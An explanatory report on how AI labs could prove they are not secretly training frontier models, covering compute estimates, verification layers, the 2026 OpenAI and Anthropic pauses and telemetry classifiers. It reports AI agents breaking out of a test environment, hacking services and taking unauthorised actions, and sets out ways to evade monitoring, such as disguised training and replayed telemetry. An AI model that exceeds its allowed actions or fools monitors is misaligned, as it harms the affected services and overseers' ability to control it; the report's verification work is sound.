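# How an AI lab could prove to its rivals that it is not secretly training a frontier model

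## What a lab would have to show, and how large a frontier training run is

AI training verification is the practice of checking what an AI developer has and has not used its computers for. The field takes its vocabulary from computer security and many of its methods from nuclear arms control. A prover makes a claim about its own conduct, and a verifier tests it. Here the prover is a company that develops AI models (a "lab"), and it claims that it is not training a new frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at least as capable as any yet built. The verifier is a rival lab, a government or someone acting for either. The problem became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both announced training pauses.

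A lab's claim that it is not secretly training a frontier model is hard to support because the lab has no model to produce as evidence. It can only account for its computers and then persuade a suspicious competitor that the account leaves nothing out.

### Training, inference and experiments

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, sets the weights by having the model predict huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then adjusts them further. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, without changing the weights.

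The same AI chips can do all of this work. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA, though Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves. People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication.

A lab that has stopped training still serves its users and probably still runs experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A verifier will therefore find busy chips whether or not the lab is honest, and has to work out what they are being used for.

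### Three meanings of "we are not training"

The narrowest claim is that the lab has begun no new pre-training run. Anthropic's delay is of this kind. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), the delay does not affect the rest of its research and development. A lab can keep such a promise while it post-trains its current models and tests recipes for the next one. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes those tests as essential before a lab commits to a long and costly pre-training run. The claim therefore does not mean that work on the next model has stopped, and a lab may end a pause with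 a better plan than it had at the start.

A promise of "no training of any kind" would close that gap, but it would be much harder to check because it covers every change to every model, down to a small adjustment made on a handful of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND think tank, leaves small-scale computing out of its scope because small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise with methods that rely on random samples and approximate measurements, and because policing small jobs would mean intruding on ordinary computers. The promise would also restrict an honest lab more, since it could no longer use post-training to correct faults in the models it already offers.

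In a third version, the lab promises not to do any training run above a set size. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine this version in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Its appeal is that compliance can be checked through bookkeeping. The lab records what its chips did, the verifier confirms the records, and the lab then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a run above the limit.

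It is hard to decide what counts as one run. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does not treat fine-tuned versions as separate models. This is sensible for a catalogue, but in a pause agreement it would let a lab do a large amount of reinforcement learning on an old model and report no new run. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training and accept that later agreements may have to cover post-training or inference. Of the three claims, a size limit seems the easiest to prove, provided that post-training counts toward the total.

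### A worked example

The usual rule of thumb for the compute that a training run needs is

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The formula counts "active" parameters because many large models send each token through only part of the network.

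Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that builds verification tools, uses the example of a training run on 40 trillion tokens, at 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP per token. By the formula, the model has 4 trillion active parameters. The run takes 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total, or about 10^27. The brief's unit of hardware is an NVIDIA rack of 72 chips, wired together closely enough to work as one machine. It assumes that a rack can reach a peak of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second and that training sustains 40% of this, or 2.88 × 10^17. The 40% is in line with what Meta reported for its Llama 3 model. At the sustained rate, 10^27 FLOP would take one rack about 3.5 billion seconds, or 110 years. To finish in three months, a lab would need about 440 racks, or 32,000 chips.

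NVIDIA's *Hardware* page lists this rack's power consumption as about 120 kilowatts, so 440 racks draw about 53 megawatts. Supermicro, which sells its own version of the rack, lists 125 to 135 kilowatts, which would raise the total to 55 to 59 megawatts. Cooling and other site overheads typically add another 20 to 40%.

These figures are probably too low. The peak speed in the brief matches the rack's headline rating for 8-bit arithmetic, which assumes that the chips can skip a fixed share of zeros in the calculation. Ordinary training doesn't use this shortcut, so its peak speed is about half as high. The run would then need about 880 racks and 106 megawatts.

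The power a run needs can also be estimated from the number of chips. Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, after an older NVIDIA chip that its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 10^27 FLOP in three months takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents. Going by Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, that much computing draws about 130 megawatts, so the 53 megawatts are best read as a minimum.

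The largest site that Epoch AI was tracking in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. The example run would occupy about 11% of the site's computing power for three months, or all of it for ten days at the same efficiency. It would take up about a fifth of the capacity of Microsoft's Atlanta site, the fifth-largest by computing power. It would use 9% of the total computing power available to OpenAI at the end of 2025, which was some 1.7 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate.

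A frontier run needs as much electricity as a small city but is only a modest share of a leading lab's everyday computing, so its size alone does not make it impossible to hide. The uncertainty in public power estimates is larger than the power a run uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a site like Colossus 2 means a margin of several hundred megawatts. The estimates also describe capacity, and actual consumption is usually 60 to 80% of that.

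The lab could also use sites it does not own. According to Epoch AI, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves a great deal of capacity that a lab could rent.

Any fixed size also goes out of date. In September 2025 no known run had reached 10^27 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) gave the largest, for xAI's Grok 4, as about 5 × 10^26. The biggest runs of 2026 have probably reached 10^27. By Epoch AI's measure, the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a run of constant size takes up half as much of the leading site after each doubling. Lowering the limit creates other problems. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 44 racks on Lucid Computing's assumptions, or 88 on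 the stricter ones, and Epoch AI expected about 30 models above that size by the start of 2027.

### Declared and undeclared compute

A lab that cannot directly show that it did no forbidden training run can try to show this partly by accounting for the runs it did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the first detailed scheme of this type for AI training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The lab would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and test whether the training described in the transcripts would produce the snapshots. Governments would track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. Later work adopts Shavit's assumption that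 the opponent is a "covert adversary" who will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The proposal had an obvious weakness even then, because hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many of them without the security features it relied on.

Baker and colleagues turned the approach into a general framework with two requirements. Declared uses of computing must comply with the rules, and there must be no undeclared uses. If both hold, all large-scale use complies.

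A lab could make a false declaration, truthfully declare forbidden work, or run undeclared work on computers that the verifier may or may not know about. A paused lab therefore has to establish four things: that the work it reports is the work it did, that none of this work is a frontier training run, that its known data centres did nothing else of any size, and that it has no large cluster elsewhere, owned or rented.

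The last two concern completeness, which is where a negative claim usually fails. A lab could let a verifier examine every declared job in full and still prove nothing about a rented site on another continent. Baker and colleagues argue that a cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest of the four checks. If three checks each catch 95% of violations and the fourth catches 30%, the system catches about 30%. Baker and colleagues note that this is a simplification, because a lab might spread a violation over several routes or find the least guarded route too expensive.

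They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points by itself.

1. On-chip security features produce signed records of what each AI chip ran, which the verifier can analyse without seeing the lab's secrets.
2. Network taps, devices that both sides have examined, copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work.
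3. Analog sensors measure physical signs such as power draw, and the verifier checks whether the declared work, parts of which it runs again on trusted machines, accounts for all the computing that took place.
4. Whistleblower programmes give employees a safe way, and a reason, to report a violation.
5. Interviews put questions to staff and look for inconsistencies in the answers.
6. National intelligence agencies collect evidence of their own through human sources, hacking and intercepted communications.

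The layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, but it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many employees would have to know about a violation and how loyal they are. The first three layers can probably be circumvented until much more engineering is done. Baker and colleagues also wrote with states in mind, and a lab has no lawful equivalent of the sixth layer for checking on a competitor.

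Their definition of "large-scale" is thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The example run is well within that range. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 3,200 to 6,300 chips is close to the lower limit, where measurement errors begin to matter.

### How much a clean result should count

No check gives certainty. How far a result should shift a rival's opinion depends on the check's detection rate, which is the share of real violations it catches, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest activity it wrongly flags.

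Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is secretly training, and a check with a 90% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate finds nothing. Among 1,000 such labs, 20 of the 200 that cheat would pass the check, along with 776 of the 800 honest ones. Cheating labs would make up 20 of the 796 that pass, so the rival's suspicion should fall from 20% to about 2.5%.

The same calculation is quicker with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the lab is cheating divided by its probability if the lab is honest. For a clean result, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.97, or about 0.103. The rival starts with odds of 1 to 4 (0.25) that the lab is cheating and multiplies them by 0.103 to get odds of 0.026, which is again a probability of about 2.5%. A ratio near one means the evidence barely changes the rival's estimate, and the further the ratio falls below one, the more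 a clean result reassures the rival.

An alarm is 30 times as likely from a cheating lab as from an honest one (0.90 / 0.03), so it would raise the suspicion from 20% to 88%. That still leaves about one chance in eight that the lab is innocent. An honest lab checked every week for three months has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if the weekly errors are independent, so it needs an agreed way to clear its name.

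With the starting suspicion at 20% and the false-alarm rate at 3%, the value of a clean result depends almost entirely on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 3% | 20% |

In the last row the check flags cheats and honest labs equally often, so it carries no information.

A clean result from a check with an unknown detection rate is therefore weak evidence, because the rival has no number to put into the calculation. The rival needs the detection rate for the method of concealment that the check handles worst, because a covert adversary will pick that method. A guessed average over all possible violations, say 50%, is the wrong quantity. If nobody has seriously tried to defeat the check, the detection rate for the worst-handled method could be close to zero, and a cautious rival will leave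 its suspicion near 20%.

Trials can narrow the uncertainty about how often a check detects hidden training runs. If testers stage 30 hidden runs and the check catches all of them, the detection rate for that kind of concealment is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. If they stage only ten and it catches all ten, the lower bound is 74% at the same confidence level. Neither result applies to concealment methods the testers did not think of.

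Gaps in coverage weaken a check just as a low detection rate does. Suppose a check catches 90% of violations at declared sites and none elsewhere. If the rival thinks a cheating lab would be equally likely to train at a declared site or elsewhere, the effective detection rate is 45%, and a clean result lowers suspicion only to about 12%. If the rival expects the lab to cheat elsewhere, a clean result doesn't lower its suspicion at all.

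A second check helps when its failures are independent of the first one's, because the likelihood ratios then multiply. Two clean results from independent checks of the 90% type would lower the rival's estimate from 20% to about 0.3%. But two checks that both start from the lab's own list of data centres will both miss a site the lab left off it.

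## The training pauses OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had paused some of their training. Neither claimed to have stopped developing AI, and outsiders had little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts. An announcement is the easiest support a lab can offer for a claim that it is not training, and these episodes give some idea of how far rivals can rely on it.

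### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It had slowed model development partly because of the incident and partly because of early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own risk rules.

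OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the statement came out. Immediately after the incident, it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed those workloads one by one. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI did not mention pre-training, so readers could not tell whether it had paused any.

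OpenAI had told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company did not reply when Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), a later Associated Press story, dates the first halt to July. Without a start date, even someone with perfect power readings from every OpenAI site would not know which two weeks to examine.

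### Anthropic's pause, and another at OpenAI

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI's statement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had itself stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents it had reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute. Like OpenAI, Anthropic partly blamed its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise.

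Only about five weeks passed between the incident reports and the disclosure, so a pause of several weeks had probably begun by 19 August. If it had, a rival reading the news that day would have assumed that Anthropic was training as usual. Observers who cannot tell from outside that a lab has paused are also unlikely to notice if a lab claims to have paused but keeps training.

OpenAI paused again in late September. Condon reports that it halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge. It expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

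### Anthropic's delay in November

The November claim was more specific. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces the main paragraph. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) than it had reached. It therefore delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model weights better and to improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

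Anthropic will extend the delay if it has not made satisfactory progress by January. The company did not name a model or give a launch date, Rojas reports, and its small-scale research continues. Amodei conceded in a footnote that this research would let the company make up some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it.

The same essay contained other restraints that are easy to confuse with the training delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A lab can withhold a model from the public while training its successor at full speed, so a pause in releases doesn't show whether training has paused. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experimental waiting period that Anthropic also adopted, which restricts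 inference but not training. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making later models more capable.

### A delay or an ordinary gap?

A commenter called Archimedes asked under StanislavKrym's post whether the announcement was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on post-training anyway.

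Anthropic claims that it will not start a pre-training run before January and that it would otherwise have started one in November. A rival worried about secret training needs to know whether a run has started. Judging Anthropic's sincerity requires evidence of its schedule before the decision, which even complete proof that the chips did no pre-training would not provide.

The table sets out what an observer with full access would expect to find in each case.

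| Observation | Genuine delay | Ordinary gap called a delay | Secret pre-training | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large pre-training run before January | Yes | Yes | No | The lab and perhaps its cloud providers |
| Many staff leave frontier teams for safety work | Likely | Less likely | Unlikely, as the run needs them | Employees; rivals only in part |
| Next model arrives later than first planned | Likely | No | No | Anyone who knows the original date |
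| Computing costs fall | Slightly, if at all | No | No | The lab; investors see only totals |
| Older plans show a November start | Yes | No | Probably | The lab and anyone it lets in |

The staff transfers are the most useful evidence that Anthropic has made public. According to Rojas, the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, having already moved dozens in recent months. If Anthropic were simply between runs, some pre-training staff might have little to do and could be lent out with little disruption, but its reinforcement learning staff would be busy with post-training. Transfers from the reinforcement learning team therefore count against Archimedes' explanation, though how strongly depends on how many of the transferred employees come from that team.

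The release date is much less useful because Anthropic never gave one. A new generation of models released very soon after January would suggest that training had started early, but a lab that had trained in secret could delay releasing the model.

Spending would also change very little. The example run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 9% of the computing power of a company with OpenAI's resources for three months, so delaying it by six weeks would free about 4.5% of one quarter's computing. Delaying a larger run would free more, but the lab would probably use the chips for other work or have to pay for them anyway. Anthropic now publishes accounts as a listed company, but quarterly totals are too coarse to reveal a shift of this kind.

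The best evidence would be planning records from before the decision to pause, such as training schedules and chip reservations. Outsiders cannot see these records, but an evaluator working inside the company might. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses a related measure, in which labs would register their research plans with inspectors in advance. A lab that had registered the start date of a training run could later show how long it had delayed the run. It would have to register every run routinely, because otherwise it could register a date it never meant to keep and take credit for the delay.

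Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied to Archimedes that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone would blow the whistle. This is a better argument against secret training than against calling an ordinary gap between training runs a pause. Engineers working on a secret run would know that the company was lying. But schedules slip and intentions change, so few employees could be sure that nobody had meant to start a run in November.

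The absence of a leak is stronger evidence for a lab's claim when a false claim would be more likely to leak. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a false claim would leak within six weeks, and no chance of a leak if the claim is true. Six weeks without a leak then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers a 20% suspicion that the claim is false only to about 15%. The real probability of a leak depends on how many people would know the claim was false and how safe they would feel coming forward.

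### What a costly action adds

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too burdensome for someone whose claim was false. Announcing a pause is about as easy for a cheating lab as for an honest one, so the likelihood ratio of the announcement is close to one. Suppose instead that 60% of honest labs in this position would move 100 researchers off their frontier teams, but only 15% of cheating labs would, because the rest need those people for the secret run. The likelihood ratio of the move would be 0.25, and a rival that saw it would lower its estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to about 6%. These percentages are invented, but any such signal must burden a cheating lab more than an honest one, and the rival must be able to see it.

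The six lost weeks do not meet the visibility condition. Only an honest lab loses them, but a rival cannot confirm the loss without confirming that the lab did no training, which is what the lab is trying to prove.

The size of the loss is also unclear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to estimate the effect on dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was that the delay set back their arrival by only two to three days, because research continues, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Under the same model, keeping to the 14-day waiting period throughout the coming acceleration would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two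 weeks. The two views are compatible because Amodei was describing the delay to a training run, while Lifland was estimating the delay in reaching a level of ability.

A lab that gives up little by pausing has little reason to fake the pause. A LessWrong commenter called Afterimage made this argument, doubting that Anthropic would throw away the trust it has for very minor gains. But a small sacrifice is weak evidence of what the company would give up if more were at stake.

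Rivals can see little of what a lab loses by pausing. OpenAI itself reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research in August, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covered. Investors do not seem to have treated Anthropic's delay as a loss. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although other news may have moved them. An apparent sacrifice may also have been involuntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic to act in ways that are not obvious.

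The company's stock market debut on 19 November increased the legal risk of lying, because a listed company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits and penalties. This gives a rival some reason to believe a plain statement of fact, such as that no pre-training run has begun, but less reason to believe a statement about what the company had intended to do.

### Demands for a pause that others can check

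In a blog post on 4 June, months before its first pause, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company said the leading labs would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Anthropic offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics, and it did not answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown or pause would work. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days before the post. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

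In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan. When Anthropic disclosed its pause around 1 September, it also called for a "verifiable" mechanism for coordinated pacing.

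Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. Adler wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and better use of the time gained. Predictability makes checking easier. If a lab states beforehand what it will stop, when, and on what conditions it will resume, a verifier can measure normal activity first and then look for the change. Outsiders could not do this in August. The November delay comes closer to allowing this, since it concerns one kind of training and has a provisional end date, but Anthropic announced it only after the planned start month had almost passed.

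By mid-September the debate had turned to who would do the checking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and four leading US developers endorsed a potential pause. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) explains why this unity achieved little. Critics saw companies warning of catastrophe while preparing to raise enormous sums from investors. Some, including the White House adviser David Sacks, suspected that a slowdown on the labs' terms would preserve their lead.

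The choice of evaluator was also contentious. Anthropic had suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Sceptics pointed to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic that they thought competitors would never accept. If a rival believes an evaluator would overlook a violation, a clean report gives the rival almost no evidence of compliance, however thorough the inspection was.

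### Why a limit on capability is a different promise

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

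perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

A promise to stay below a capability limit covers what a lab's models can do, not whether the lab is training. A lab could train continuously and stay within the limit, or stop all training when it already had a model beyond it. To support the capability promise, the lab can hand over a model for testing. But if rivals suspect that it has a stronger model in reserve, it must also account for its computers to show that no such model exists, as it would to prove that it was not training.

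Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its perplexity, so a perplexity limit, like a pause in pre-training alone, would not stop labs from improving models this way.

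### Research that continues during a pause

OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's November delay both left small-scale research running. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, examined how governments might verify limits on such research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, and calls computing on this small scale "effectively undetectable". Eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation could perform 10^21 FLOP in about two days with 8-bit arithmetic, or just under four with 16-bit. The 10^27 FLOP run in the earlier example needs a million times as many operations.

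A paused lab can collect promising ideas from small experiments almost invisibly, but to find out which of them will work in a frontier model, it needs larger tests, which use more chips and are harder to hide. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail when a lab scales them up, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales.

Even if every chip in a data centre is running inference on a finished model, the lab can be using that model to help build its successor, by having it propose experiments and write the code for them. According to ABC News, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. Six weeks without pre-training may therefore slow a lab less than it once would have.

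Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce limits on research. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering seem the most promising against secret projects. For known organisations, Scher favours automated review of code and monitoring of what models are asked to do. Inspectors could also check training on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder to scale up the results of hidden experiments. These proposals assume a legal ban on some research. Anthropic has not promised to stop its small-scale work, but continuing it reduces what a rival gains from the delay.

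Under one of the 28, five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work was under way or planned. This would be a small improvement on an essay by a chief executive. Scher compares it with the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act, under which executives certify their company's financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements would require few resources, and a lab could offer them now, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary. Checks on what the chips are doing would be harder to get past by lying, but most still need substantial development.

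## Telling training from other work by power draw and chip telemetry

AI chips draw power, heat up and exchange data in patterns that depend on what they are computing, and training produces different patterns from inference. A verifier can look for these patterns in telemetry, which is a chip's readings of its own state, or in the electricity flowing into a chip or a whole site. A lab would find it harder to mislead its rivals with this evidence than with an announcement, and infrequent readings reveal little about the lab's models or data.

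### Why training leaves a physical trace

By the earlier formula, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. The extra computation is the backward pass, after which the chip updates the weights. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power draw drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip helps more than anything else in recognising training.

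Large training runs leave a second trace because their chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data, then waits while all of them combine their results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a chip can run close to its maximum rated power while computing and fall close to its idle level while communicating. The cycle can take less than a second or tens of seconds, depending on the job. Since the chips pause together, their dips in power add up across the site.

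Inference servers answer different users at different times, so their power peaks tend not to coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training clusters leave about 3% of their power supply unused at peak, compared with about 21% for inference clusters. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not produce the repeated site-wide fluctuations that training does.

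### Reading the chip's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the most extensive test of chip telemetry, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Collecting these readings did not measurably slow the work.

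Their 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours on nine chip models, from a laptop card to NVIDIA's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Software calculated 166 statistics from each 30-second window of readings, including how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which pools the votes of several hundred decision trees, then classified the chip as training or not training.

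Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole dataset. It detected 98.9% of training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, and worked almost as well with five-second windows of data. When they left one chip model out of the data used to build the classifier and then tested it on that model, accuracy was above 99%.

The study also pitted a monitor against an evader over five rounds. In each round the evader tried new ways to disguise training as other work, and the monitor then added examples of these disguises to the classifier's data. A classifier built only from ordinary work completely missed some of the 20 families of disguise in the contest, but it caught a disguise every time once it had examples of it.

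A rival should care more about disguises that were not in the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari tested these by withholding one family of disguises at a time. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. On machines with several chips, detection was at least 99.6% for all four families they tried, partly because chips that train together have to exchange data, which they do in a recognisable pattern.

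In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked, and its new disguises got past the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the monitor had learned from some of these disguises, it caught the ones it had not yet seen between 43% and 87% of the time. A covert adversary would choose the one caught least often. With a 98.9% detection rate, a clean result would lower a rival's suspicion from 20% to 0.3%, but with a 43% rate, suspicion would fall only to 13%.

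That may be too pessimistic for a frontier run, which needs thousands of chips working together. But Rahman and Tajdari did not test this last kind of disguise on a multi-chip machine, so the 99.6% figure does not cover it either.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 3,060 chips each time it checked a site with 100,000 chips and no training. If it checked every chip every 30 seconds, it would raise nearly nine million false flags a day.

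In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97% of the flags were correct, but 62% of the runs were training, and the share of correct flags falls steeply when training is rare. The table applies the average rates from their tests to one pass over 100,000 chips.

| Chips secretly training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,060 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
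| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 32,000 | 31,648 | 2,081 | 94% |

Combining readings over time filters out most random errors. If errors were independent and the verifier acted only after three flags in a row on the same chip, it would wrongly act on about three innocent chips in 100,000 and still catch 97% of ordinary training. Longer records would also help detect disguised training. In an hour of 120 readings, a chip running disguised training that is detected 43% of the time would be flagged about 52 times, and an innocent chip about four times.

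But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because some legitimate work consistently resembles training physically. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 inference and other non-training set-ups on one chip model and found that 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training, so their classifier relies on patterns over time instead. If a few workloads cause most of the false alarms, the classifier will flag the same chips on every pass, and longer monitoring won't clear them.

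Counting flags across many chips would expose a large hidden run. A run on 32,000 of the 100,000 chips would raise the number of flagged chips from about 3,060 to 33,700, or to 15,800 if the classifier caught only 43% of the run. Either increase would be obvious at a site that claimed to run only inference. A smaller run is harder to spot because the normal rate of false alarms varies with the work. If a new product pushed that rate from 3% to 4%, the extra flags would look like 1,000 more chips in training. The verifier would need to measure each site's normal rate beforehand and investigate whenever it changed.

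### What the classifier cannot settle

Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips and trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, whereas the example run in the first section needs 32,000 to 63,000 chips. They expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, but they did not test this. They also did not test Google's or Amazon's chips.

The readings must also be genuine. Software under the lab's control collects them, so the lab could invent the numbers or replay readings from a day with no secret training. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the lab cannot do this, but preventing it would require hardware that signs its readings. The method is easier to apply when a lab rents chips, since the cloud provider controls the underlying machine and can take the readings itself.

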